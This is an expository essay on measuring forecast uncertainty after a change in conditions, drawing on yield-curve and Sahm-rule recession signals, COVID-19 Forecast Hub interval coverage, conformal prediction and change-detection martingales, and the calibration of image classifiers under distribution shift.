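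In *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Richard Crump and Nikolay Gospodinov tried to measure the uncertainty that comes from having so few recessions. They reshuffled past data on interest rates and growth 999 times and re-estimated the probability each time. For April 2025 their estimate was 51%, with a 68% interval from 39% to 64%. A second model, which also used how far the three-month rate was from its recent average, gave 75%, with a narrower interval, from 67% to 82%. No recession appears to have begun in the following year. The second interval was narrow because reshuffling the past data hardly changed the estimate, but this method couldn't allow for a relationship between rates and recessions that was absent from those data.

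### The reasons for expecting an exception

In January 2023, Harvey said he had reasons to believe his own indicator was "flashing a false signal". *Inverted yield curve signal* lists those reasons as an unusual job market, layoffs concentrated in technology, strong consumers and banks, and a yield curve that was not inverted once adjusted for inflation.

The inflation adjustment was the most promising. Estrella notes that Harvey's 1988 work already used inflation-adjusted rates, so Harvey had not invented the adjustment to explain away an awkward result. Suppose the three-month rate is 4.4% and the ten-year rate is 3.5%, so the curve is inverted by 0.9 percentage points. If investors expect inflation of 4% over the next three months, at an annual rate, and 2.5% a year over the next decade, the real rates are 0.4% and 1.0%, and the real curve slopes upwards. A forecaster could have done the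 same calculation for the inversions before the recessions of 1973, 1980 and 1981, when inflation was also high. If the real curve had sloped upwards before those recessions, a forecaster using Harvey's argument would have dismissed three correct signals.

The labour shortage was easy to confirm. In early 2022 there were nearly two job openings for every unemployed person, the most since records began in December 2000. Claremont McKenna College's *Is there an increased probability of recession within the next 12 months* cited the strong job market in 2022 when it declined to predict a recession, although it raised its estimate of the probability of one. But only three recessions had occurred since those records began, and unemployment is usually low just before a recession, as it was in February 2020, at 3.5%.

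The strength of consumers and banks was harder to judge. Silicon Valley Bank failed two months after Harvey's interview, and there was still no recession. One way to measure households' strength is to add the share of income they spend on debt payments to the recession model. In one version that Chinn reported, the probability of recession never rose above 24%, and in another that added foreign term spreads, it peaked at 41% (Econbrowser (2024)). Debt payments could have been a useful warning that the signal was weak, but Chinn published these results after the expected recession had not occurred, when any model that gave a low probability would have looked good.

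Harvey had also counted on the Fed to stop raising rates, but it kept raising them until July 2023. By March 2024 he thought it was too early to drop the recession call, according to Econbrowser's *Inverted yield curve no longer reliable recession flag, strategists say* (2024). Stating a condition in advance makes a claim easier to test, but here anyone who dropped the claim when the condition failed would have had a worse forecast.

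Some market strategists argued that an unusually low term premium was holding down long-term rates, so the inversion was a weaker sign of recession than usual. Similar arguments had been wrong before. The Kenan Institute's *This Reliable Economic Indicator Is Still Flashing Green* notes that people attributed the inversion in 2000 to a change in the supply of Treasury bonds, and the one in 2006 to a global savings glut. Recessions began in 2001 and 2007. Chinn tested the argument by subtracting an estimate of the premium from the ten-year rate, and found that past inversions lined up with recessions much as they had without the adjustment. However, Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession* shows that a model using the adjusted spread never put the chance of a recession above 50% in this episode. The low premium may therefore have justified forecasting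 a lower probability of recession, but not ignoring the yield curve.

The near-term forward spread, a rival indicator, provided a clearer test. It compares the three-month rate that markets expect in six quarters with the current three-month rate, so the term premium on ten-year bonds affects it much less. *Monetary Policy, Inflation Outlook, and Recession Probabilities* (2022) cites research by Engstrom and Sharpe that found it a better predictor than long-term spreads. In early 2022 the spread was still well above zero, which was a good reason to discount the first inversion of the ten-year and two-year rates. That reason no longer applied by the end of the year, when the near-term spread had also inverted.

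### The Sahm rule

In summer 2024 a second trusted rule, the Sahm rule, signaled a recession. It compares the average unemployment rate over the latest three months with its lowest three-month average in the past year. A rise of half a percentage point signals that a recession has begun. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed the rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. In July 2024 unemployment reached 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, against a low of 3.6%, so the reading was 0.53.

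The rule had identified every recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start. These were the same eight recessions Harvey counted, so the two rules' perfect records were much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would have been.

Before the signal, Sahm had warned that it might be false, because immigration and people returning to the workforce after the pandemic were increasing the number of jobseekers. In a workforce of 100 people with four unemployed, unemployment rises from 4% to 5% if one worker loses a job. If nobody loses a job but one newcomer starts looking for work, it rises to 5/101, or 4.95%. The two increases count almost equally under the rule, but employment falls to 95 in the first case and stays at 96 in the second.

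Anyone could therefore test her explanation by looking at employment. BMO's review that summer found payrolls, real incomes and consumer spending at or near their highest levels of the cycle, as she would have expected. But employment in the separate survey of households had fallen by 0.3% in nine months, which new jobseekers alone can't explain. Another reason for doubt was that the labour force grew faster in the 1970s without setting off a false alarm. The evidence supported Sahm's explanation but didn't prove it, so a forecaster would have been right to lower the probability of recession substantially, but not to zero. By 30 November 2026 the rule's reading was zero and unemployment was 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Nov. 30* (2026).

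### "This time is different"

Harvey and Sahm were both saying that this time was different, a phrase with a bad reputation in economics. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff used it as the title of their 2009 history of financial crises, which covers 66 countries and eight centuries. They found that before one crisis after another, lenders and officials had explained why the old limits on debt and asset prices no longer applied. Before 2007, many people argued that foreign savers would keep financing American borrowing because US markets were uniquely safe and sophisticated. The savings glut, which people cited to dismiss the 2006 inversion, was part of the same argument.

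This history is good evidence that such claims are common before crises, but weaker evidence that crises usually follow them, because a history of crises leaves out most of the claims that turned out to be right or harmless. Suppose crises occur in 20 of 200 periods, and people say that this time is different before 18 of them, but also in 60 of the 180 calm periods. A crisis then follows 18 of the 78 claims, or 23%. That is more than double the 10% base rate, but most of the claims are still not followed by a crisis. Reinhart and Rogoff also wrote mainly about debt and banking crises, so their evidence applies less directly to an ordinary recession.

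A forecaster can learn more from the content of a claim than from how often people make claims like it. One test is whether forecasters could have used the same reason to dismiss earlier signals that turned out to be right. The low term premium fails this test, since people had used versions of that argument in 2000 and 2006. A claim is also more useful if it implies that some other number will move differently than it did in the past. Sahm's explanation, for example, implied that employment should hold up while unemployment rose. "Consumers are strong" is closer to hope unless the person saying it names a measure, such as debt payments, and a level at which they would change their mind.

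In January 2023, a forecaster could have put the chance of a recession starting within 18 months at 90% if the old pattern still held and 25% if it did not, since about a quarter of all 18-month periods contain the start of a recession. With a 30% chance that Harvey was right and the pattern no longer held, the forecast would have been 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 25% = 70.5%.

### After the false signal

In June 2024 Chinn listed four possible explanations for the missing recession. The recession might already have started without showing in the preliminary data, it might still be coming, the model might be wrong, or the outcome might just be luck. The official record has since ruled out the first explanation. The second can be right only if the warning has no time limit, in which case nothing could ever prove the warning wrong.

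It is much harder to choose between a broken model and bad luck. On Harvey's count the record is now eight out of nine, and the rule of succession puts the next inversion at 82%, down from 90%. That treats the latest case like any other. Suppose instead that a forecaster had thought before 2022 that there was a 10% chance the curve had stopped working. A working curve would miss 10% of the time and a broken one 75% of the time, so after the miss the chance that it is broken is

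(0.1 × 0.75)/(0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 45%.

The forecast chance of a recession after the next inversion would then be about 60%. A second miss would raise the chance that the yield curve no longer predicts recessions to 86%, but recessions come only every six years or so, so a forecaster may wait a long time for another case.

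## Covid-19 forecasts: prediction intervals when conditions change

Recessions are rare, but Covid forecasters could check their forecasts against outcomes every week. During 2020 and 2021, dozens of teams published weekly forecasts for every US state, with prediction intervals to show their uncertainty. Those intervals were fairly reliable on average but much less reliable when a wave was growing. Statisticians have since developed several ways to widen intervals after errors or to raise an alarm when errors become unusual. Both approaches need a steady supply of outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

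### The Forecast Hub

In April 2020, a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths from universities, government agencies, companies and individuals. For each death forecast, a team submitted 23 quantiles. A 97.5% quantile of 150, for example, meant that the team saw a 97.5% chance of 150 deaths or fewer that week. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile.

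The Hub combined the submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble. From late July 2020, it set each quantile of the ensemble to the median of the models' values. For example, if three models put the 97.5% quantile at 120, 150 and 400 deaths, the ensemble's value would be 150, whereas the mean would be 223. Using the median limits the effect of one extreme forecast, even when that forecast correctly predicts a surge.

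To score an interval, the Hub's evaluators started with its width and added a penalty if the outcome fell outside:

score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the interval.

Here α is the share of outcomes expected to fall outside the interval, so it is 0.5 for a 50% interval. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30. The width is 20, and the penalty is 2/α = 4 times the 10 by which the outcome fell below the interval, for a score of 60 (lower is better). The weighted interval score combines these scores for all of a forecast's intervals. Because width adds to the score, a team can't do well just by making its intervals very wide.

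### Coverage for deaths and cases

Cramer and colleagues compared Covid-19 death forecasts from 28 models over 79 weeks, up to October 2021. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple models, had 39% less error than a simple baseline that repeated the latest week's figure and set its intervals from past weekly changes. The ensemble's 50% intervals contained 53% of outcomes, and its 95% intervals contained 90%. Most individual models were more overconfident than the ensemble, and the worst model's 95% intervals contained only 31% of outcomes.

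Coverage was less reliable during waves. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. Cramer and colleagues chose these waves in hindsight, and warn that judging forecasts only at turning points favours models that always predict dramatic change.

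Case forecasts did worse than death forecasts. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most states' case numbers fell outside the ensemble's 95% intervals even one week ahead. Deaths were easier to forecast because rising cases gave several weeks' warning, while case forecasters had no equally good early indicator.

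*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports similar problems with influenza forecasts. The table gives the coverage of the main ensemble in each project.

| Ensemble forecasts | Outcomes inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|
| Covid deaths, whole period | 90% |
| Covid deaths, waves in North Dakota and Florida | under 80% |
| Covid cases one week ahead, November 2020 | under 50% |
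| Flu admissions one week ahead, 2022–23 | 86% |
| Flu admissions four weeks ahead, 2022–23 | 78% |

The case models' forecasts also lagged behind changes in trend. Their confident forecasts of an increase came most often for weeks when cases were peaking. Only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. When cases were rising or falling quickly, the baseline beat most teams even though it always predicted no change, because its intervals were wider. Forecasters who can't tell which way a trend will go can still do better than most by using wider intervals.

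Human judgement may have helped a little. Only one Covid team's 95% prediction intervals for cases reached at least 90% coverage at every geographic scale, and that team chose its model's weights by hand each week. For flu, the only model with coverage above 80% from October 2022 to January 2023 relied on human judgement. Both examples are weak evidence, because the Covid team stopped forecasting in June 2021, before the Delta wave, and there were too few forecasts from the flu model for it to qualify for the full-season comparison.

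*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* reports that the timing of turning points was hard to predict in Australia too, and that forecasts tended to overshoot peaks. In the example forecasts from 2022, the actual peaks still fell inside the prediction intervals. One forecast had an extremely broad interval because a single very uncertain model widened the whole ensemble. Using a median would probably have prevented this.

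### Setting the width from past errors

Conformal prediction is one remedy for overconfidence. It sets the width of an interval from the forecaster's past errors, and it works with any forecasting method. Suppose a forecaster's last nine forecasts of weekly deaths missed by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15 and 20. If the next forecast is 100 deaths, the forecaster gives an interval from 80 to 120, because the largest past error is 20.

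If the nine old errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It has a one-in-ten chance of being the largest, so the interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Using the second-largest error, 15, would give 80%. If the forecaster has n past errors and uses the k-th smallest, coverage is k/(n + 1), apart from ties. This holds even if the forecasts are poor or the errors don't follow a bell curve, although poor forecasts produce wide intervals. The guaranteed coverage is an average over many possible sets of past errors, so a forecaster whose nine errors happened to be small will have intervals that are too narrow.

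Laplace's rule of succession also assumes exchangeability, and a sudden change violates that assumption. Suppose a new wave begins, and every error is now larger than 20. The next outcome will certainly fall outside the interval. That error then replaces the oldest one in the record, and the following error has an even chance of exceeding it. After m errors from the new wave, the chance that the interval contains the next outcome is m/(m + 1). Over the first nine forecasts of the wave, the forecaster should expect about 2.8 misses instead of 0.9.

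A longer record of past errors makes the delay much longer. With 250 past errors, a 90% interval uses the 226th smallest. If every new error is larger than every old one, the first 25 forecasts after the change will all miss, which is nearly six months of weekly forecasts. After 50 new errors, coverage is still about half. With a short record, coverage recovers faster, but one unusual week can make the intervals far too wide.

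*Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) based its prediction intervals only on recent errors, because Covid changed too quickly for errors to be exchangeable over a long period. From 11 April to 10 May 2020, its intervals for cumulative deaths contained the actual count more than 83% of the time in the vast majority of counties. Forecasters can also keep the old errors but give recent ones more weight. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes this method and another that gives more weight to past cases resembling the new one. The second method works for covariate shift, when only the mix of cases has changed. It would not have helped much if a new variant made the same number of infections lead to more deaths.

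### Intervals that widen after a miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the intervals after every outcome. The forecaster keeps a running number, α, and makes each interval just wide enough to have contained a share 1 − α of past errors. After each outcome, α changes:

α_next = α + γ(target − miss).

The target is the miss rate the forecaster wants, and "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if inside. The step size γ sets how much α changes after each outcome. With a 10% target and γ = 0.05, a miss moves α from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is wide enough to cover 94.5% of past errors. A hit instead moves α to 0.105 and makes the next interval slightly narrower. Nine hits cancel one miss, so α stays level only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

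Three misses in a row would take α from 0.10 to −0.035. Whenever α is below zero, the method makes the interval infinitely wide. The next outcome is then certain to be a hit, which pushes α back up. If α rises above one, the interval is empty and the next outcome must miss. α therefore can't drift far in either direction, and because it adds up every departure from the target, the overall miss rate can't drift far either. After T forecasts, the miss rate differs from the target by at most

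(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT),

where α₁ is the starting value. Nothing in this argument depends on how the data behave, so it holds through any number of breaks. If α₁ = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 19 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 1.9 after 1,000.

The guarantee covers only the average over the whole series. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this weaker than the guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction. It can hold despite a run of misses just after a break, as long as later hits offset them. With the step size Gibbs and Candès used in their tests, γ = 0.005, α takes 23 consecutive misses to fall from 0.10 to below zero. If the new errors are all larger than any in the record, and the forecaster doesn't update the record, all 23 forecasts will miss. The intervals will then be too wide for a long time, which restores the average but doesn't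 help a hospital that ran out of beds during the wave.

A larger γ shortens the run of misses, but it also makes the intervals react to misses that happen by chance. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) simulated errors with no pattern, so there was no real change to react to. Raising γ from 0.001 to 0.128 in these simulations worsened the interval score by about 7% and did not improve coverage.

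### Tests on markets, an election and Covid deaths

Gibbs and Candès first tested their method on stock-market volatility, measured by the square of each day's price change. They refitted a standard volatility model every day to about the last five years of data and built 90% intervals around its forecasts. With a fixed α, coverage moved well away from 90% for long periods, and the intervals failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept coverage near 90%, with deviations about as large as chance alone would produce.

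They showed four of the 12 stocks they examined, choosing ones for which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12. A more serious limitation is that they averaged coverage over 500 trading days, or two years. Twenty misses in a row would lower that average by only four points, so the test is weak evidence about how the method performs in the first weeks after a break. They also divided each error by the volatility the model had forecast. When they used raw errors instead, even the adaptive method's coverage swung widely.

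Their second test imitated election night in 2020, when *The Washington Post* used a conformal method to predict vote totals by county. They predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties, arranged by time zone from east to west and in random order within each zone. When the count moved into a new time zone, coverage of the fixed intervals dropped sharply. Coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed near 90%, measured over 300 counties at a time. This setting favours the method because there were thousands of forecasts and each result arrived before the next forecast was made.

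*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) applied a related method to the Forecast Hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in California and corrected their persistent underprediction in the winter wave of 2020–21. But the adjustment also used a second model, trained on past forecasts, cases and deaths from all 50 states. Most states went through that wave at about the same time, so some of the improvement may have come from this extra information rather than from reacting to California's own misses. A forecaster who has data on comparable cases happening at the same time should use it.

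### An alarm that accumulates evidence

Forecasters can use conformal test martingales to judge whether the old record has stopped being useful, which widening the intervals doesn't show. These martingales measure the evidence against exchangeability and are updated with each observation. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) explain them as a form of gambling.

After each outcome, the forecaster calculates p, the share of all errors so far, including the newest, that are at least as large as the newest. An unusually large error has a small p. If the errors are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (with a small random adjustment for ties). An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that p will be small. In one simple bet, each outcome multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. A p of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45, and a p of 0.95 by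 0.55. If the errors are exchangeable, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler's expected capital stays at 1.

If the capital grows very large, exchangeability has probably failed. The mathematician Jean Ville proved that the capital in a fair game has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c times its starting value. An alarm that sounds when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the forecaster keeps watching. Ordinary break tests do not limit false alarms in this way when a forecaster keeps repeating them.

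If a break comes at the start and p is about 0.05 for every observation, the capital passes 100 after 13 observations. But while conditions are stable, a gambler who keeps making this bet typically loses about 4% of the capital per observation. After 100 stable observations the capital is down to about 0.01, and the same break takes 25 observations to detect. After 200 it takes 37. The new errors also join the record and gradually stop looking unusual, so the capital may stop growing before it reaches 100. Vovk and colleagues saw growth stall like this in some of their tests.

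In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) proved that the standard method's delay in detecting a break can grow in proportion to the calm period before it. They divide the starting capital among many gamblers who begin betting on different dates. Those who begin near the break have not yet lost anything, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of the calm period. The limit on false alarms still holds. If the average shifts by 1.2 standard deviations, a calm period ten times as long adds only about three observations to the delay. In a simulation of such a shift, the new method detected the latest break tested about 350 times faster than the old one. Forecasters who can accept an occasional false alarm can also use conformal versions of CUSUM, which limit how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever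 having one.

The choice of what to monitor can matter as much as the choice of alarm. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict quality ratings for white wines and then switched to red wines. With an alarm threshold of 100, the alarm for one model (a small neural network) went off after a median of 55 red wines when the gambler bet on signed errors, and after 88 when the gambler bet only on their size. For another model the figures were 156 and 720. After a change, errors often lean in one direction, as they did in the Covid waves, and their size alone doesn't show this.

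### Harmless changes and harmful ones

An alarm that responds to any change will often go off when the forecasts are still fine. In one test in *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), the mix of people in a US survey of medical spending changed in a way that made them easier to predict. The coverage of the prediction intervals rose, but the standard martingale still raised an alarm.

Prinster and colleagues added a second martingale that monitors only the inputs, such as patients' ages. When it detects a change, the main martingale starts reweighting past errors to match the new mix of cases. If the reweighting works, the main martingale raises no alarm. If it raises one anyway, the new cases are probably too different from the old ones to adjust for. An alarm from the main martingale when the second has detected no change suggests concept shift, meaning that the relationship between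 inputs and outcomes has changed. A forecaster could use this distinction to decide whether to reweight an old base rate or stop relying on it.

They also measured how quickly the method detected harmful changes on three datasets, with the chance of a false alarm held to 1%. The average delay was between 116 and 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that monitored coverage directly. Even so, collecting 116 weekly forecasts for a single state would take more than two years.

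Forecasters can detect that conditions have changed without knowing how much their forecasts will suffer. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks affected by Covid. Standard measures of distribution shift detected a change in all eight, but barely predicted which would lose the most coverage (the correlation was at most 0.19). Models that relied heavily on a single input lost more, with a correlation of 0.83. Eight tasks is a very small sample, although the correlation was similar across 16 tasks in nine fields. Forecasters who use a base rate could similarly check, before conditions change, how much of the forecast depends on one indicator, such as the yield curve.

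### When outcomes arrive late, or only once

Most forecasters have to wait for outcomes. Gibbs and Candès left open the problem of delayed outcomes, and El Halabi and Brandt studied it by running the adaptive rule with a lag. With this lag, a forecaster who predicts four weeks ahead every week has four separate values of α, each updated once every four weeks.

If a wave of cases grows for eight weeks and every forecast for those weeks misses, the intervals are widest only after the growth ends. With γ = 0.05, the forecasts for the first four weeks use the old α of 0.10, because the forecaster made them before the wave began. The forecasts for the next four weeks each reflect one miss and use an α of 0.055. Only the forecasts for week nine onwards reflect two misses and use an α of 0.01.

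The long-run guarantee also weakens. Over the Hub's 79 weeks of death forecasts, with γ = 0.05, it would limit the miss rate of one-week-ahead intervals to about 34%, compared with the intended 10%. For four-week-ahead intervals, the limit is above 100%, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Actual miss rates could be much lower, but a forecaster who counted on that would be relying on luck or on some knowledge of how epidemics behave. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) similarly has a looser guarantee as the permitted delay grows, and its method discards outcomes that arrive later than that.

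The usefulness of a late outcome depends on how long errors persist. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the errors' memory, the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. If the correlation from one week to the next is 0.6, the memory is about two weeks. After four weeks the correlation is only 0.13, so last month's miss is little help in predicting this month's. In their simulations of errors like these, reacting to past misses helped mainly when the delay was shorter than the memory. After sudden shifts, longer delays generally made coverage drop further, but didn't consistently make the drop last longer.

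Alarms are also less reliable for forecasts made far ahead. Consecutive four-week-ahead forecasts share three weeks of events, so their errors are correlated even if nothing has changed. This correlation could trigger a false alarm in a martingale that tests for exchangeability, and the 1% limit on false alarms would no longer apply. Treating 50 states as 50 observations a week causes a similar problem, because one national wave affects them all. A forecaster could keep only forecasts that don't overlap, but that would leave about 20 observations from the Hub's 79 weeks.

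None of these methods can correct a forecast in time when the question has a single outcome, such as whether a particular government will fall this year. The forecaster could pool errors from many different questions, but then the guarantee depends on the new question being exchangeable with the old ones, which is in doubt after a break. Pooling can still show that a forecaster's 90% intervals have lately contained only 70% of outcomes, which is a good reason to widen the intervals on every open question.

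Forecasters can also create faster feedback. Someone forecasting annual inflation can forecast each month's figure too, and record the size and direction of each error. In 2021, those monthly forecasts would have started to come in too low by spring, early enough for the forecaster to widen the prediction interval for the rest of the year.

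## Image classifiers on altered data: whether a model's confidence falls when it should

The methods that corrected Covid forecasts could work only once outcomes were known. A model would give an earlier warning if its confidence fell as soon as its inputs stopped resembling the data it had learned from. Image classifiers are well suited to testing this, because researchers can blur a photograph of a cat by a known amount and still know that the right answer is "cat". Blurring produces a covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the rule linking them to the answers stays the same.

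In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They then altered the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

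### How each method measures confidence

A classifier gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Here z_k is the score for class k, the sum is over all classes, and T, the temperature, is normally 1. If a photograph scores 3 for cat and 0 for dog, the probabilities are 95% and 5%. The simplest measure of confidence is the highest probability, here 95%. The probabilities add up to 100% over the classes in the training data, so a cat–dog classifier has to split them between cat and dog even when the photograph shows an aeroplane.

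Temperature scaling corrects a trained classifier's overconfidence by dividing all its scores by the same number, T, before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident but right only 85% of the time on familiar photographs held back from training. The developer adjusts T until the probabilities fit the results on those photographs. With T at 1.7, scores of 3 and 0 give the top label a probability of 85% instead of 95%. The highest score stays the highest, so the predicted labels don't change.

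Suppose fog reduces accuracy to 60% and narrows the typical gap between the scores from 3 to 1.75. Confidence is 85% without the correction and 74% with it, which is still 14 points too high. The developer chose the temperature to remove the overconfidence on clear photographs, but fog increased it.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Developers can leave it on when the model is in use, run the same image through the network many times and average the results. Ovadia and colleagues used 128 runs for each CIFAR-10 image. If the runs predict different classes, their average is less confident than a typical run.

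A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its forecast is the average of their probabilities. Training pushes the networks towards the right answers on familiar photographs but doesn't force them to agree on unfamiliar ones, so their disagreement might reveal when an image is unusual. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks in each ensemble.

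### Results on altered and unfamiliar images

To measure calibration, Ovadia and colleagues sorted predictions into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. If 600 predictions average 95% confidence and are right 90% of the time, and another 400 average 70% and are right 60% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

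The table shows this error across all altered versions of each test set. A quarter of those versions had an error at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, uncorrected | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
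| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling helped, but much less as the alterations became stronger. Ensembles did better on strongly altered images, although they had no advantage in the easiest cases. At the lower quartile for CIFAR-10, the ensemble's error was 3.1 points, against 2.2 for temperature scaling. A developer who compared the two on slightly altered images could therefore pick temperature scaling, which did worse on the most heavily altered ones.

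The ranking also depended on the task. When Ovadia and colleagues predicted clicks on online advertisements and replaced some of the data with random categories, temperature scaling had a median error of 11.3 points, worse than the 9.7 with no correction. The ensemble's error was 10.0, and dropout's was the lowest at 8.5. The ensemble still had the best Brier score at most levels of randomisation. It also usually did best on the part of the Brier score that measures calibration, which is calculated differently from the errors above.

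They tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. This may be because, if the networks' individual errors were independent, averaging five would remove 80% of the variance of those errors, and averaging 50 would remove 98%. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the networks share.

On the house numbers, a good classifier should spread its probabilities widely over the ten classes. Temperature scaling produced the widest spread, and ensembles also did well. But temperature scaling also lowered confidence on familiar photographs, so its result is weak evidence that it could distinguish them from house numbers. A harder test mixed DNA from ten known classes of bacteria with DNA from 60 unknown ones. Even with an ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right.

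### Noise in the outcome and ignorance about the model

A 50% forecast can mean that the photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify, or that the training data did not show which model is right. Researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance about the model. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

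One way to separate them is to use an ensemble. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues measure a forecast's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this measure, the ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus their disagreement, which is the variance of their probabilities for each class, summed over the classes.

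| Photograph | Model 1, chance of cat | Model 2, chance of cat | Average uncertainty of the models | Disagreement | Ensemble's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Unusual breed | 90% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Dog that both models mistake for a cat | 95% | 95% | 0.095 | 0 | 0.095 |

The ensemble's forecast is 50% for both the blurred photograph and the unusual breed, but the models disagree only about the breed. Collecting more examples should therefore help with the breed but not with the blur. How well the calculation separates these two kinds of uncertainty depends on the models, however. Both models might give 50% because neither has learned a feature that a better model would use, and the calculation would then wrongly count that uncertainty as noise.

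The misidentified dog is more worrying because both models agree on the wrong answer. Inflation forecasters had the same problem in 2021, when the spread of their forecasts was no guide to the size of their shared error.

### Whether disagreement adds information

Abe and colleagues found that disagreement among the networks in an ensemble adds little to the information in their individual probabilities. They tested ten kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, each with five networks. The networks disagreed more on new data because the individual networks were less certain. When familiar and new images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain were compared, the networks disagreed by nearly the same amount. This challenges the idea that disagreement is what makes ensembles better at handling unfamiliar data.

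Disagreement does measure how much averaging improves the Brier score, summed here over the classes. Suppose the unusual breed in the table really is a cat. The two models score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, while the ensemble scores 0.50. The improvement of 0.32 equals the disagreement, and this holds whichever answer is right.

Abe and colleagues found that a single wider network performed almost identically to an ensemble of four smaller ones and tended to improve on the same images. Ensembles also did no better on altered data than would be expected of a single model with the same accuracy on familiar data.

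Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that matched the ensembles' performance, so their result shows only that a single larger model can do as well as an ensemble. That is compatible with the 2019 experiment, in which doubling the number of filters in a network brought no improvement on moderately or heavily altered images. They don't dispute that an ensemble usually beats its own members, so averaging is still a simple way for a developer who already has several decent models to improve the forecast.

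### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Agreement between models can also help to estimate how far accuracy has fallen before anyone has labelled the new images. Earlier research had found that when models' accuracy on altered data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often fall along a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when this happens, plotting how often pairs of networks agree on each kind of data gives nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can estimate the line from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the altered data.

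The line has the form

Φ⁻¹(new rate) = a × Φ⁻¹(old rate) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For foggy CIFAR-10 images, agreement between networks gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clear images has an old position of 1.28. Its new position is 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.87, or about 81% accuracy. The line fitted to the networks' actual accuracies gives 80%.

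Where the agreement rates formed a clear line, the average error of these estimates was two percentage points or less. The method did worse on images of cancer tissue and on wildlife photographs from camera traps, where neither accuracy nor agreement followed a clear line. But a developer could have seen from the agreement rates that the estimates there were unreliable. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) reports another exception, the question-answering dataset SearchQA, where accuracy does not follow a line.

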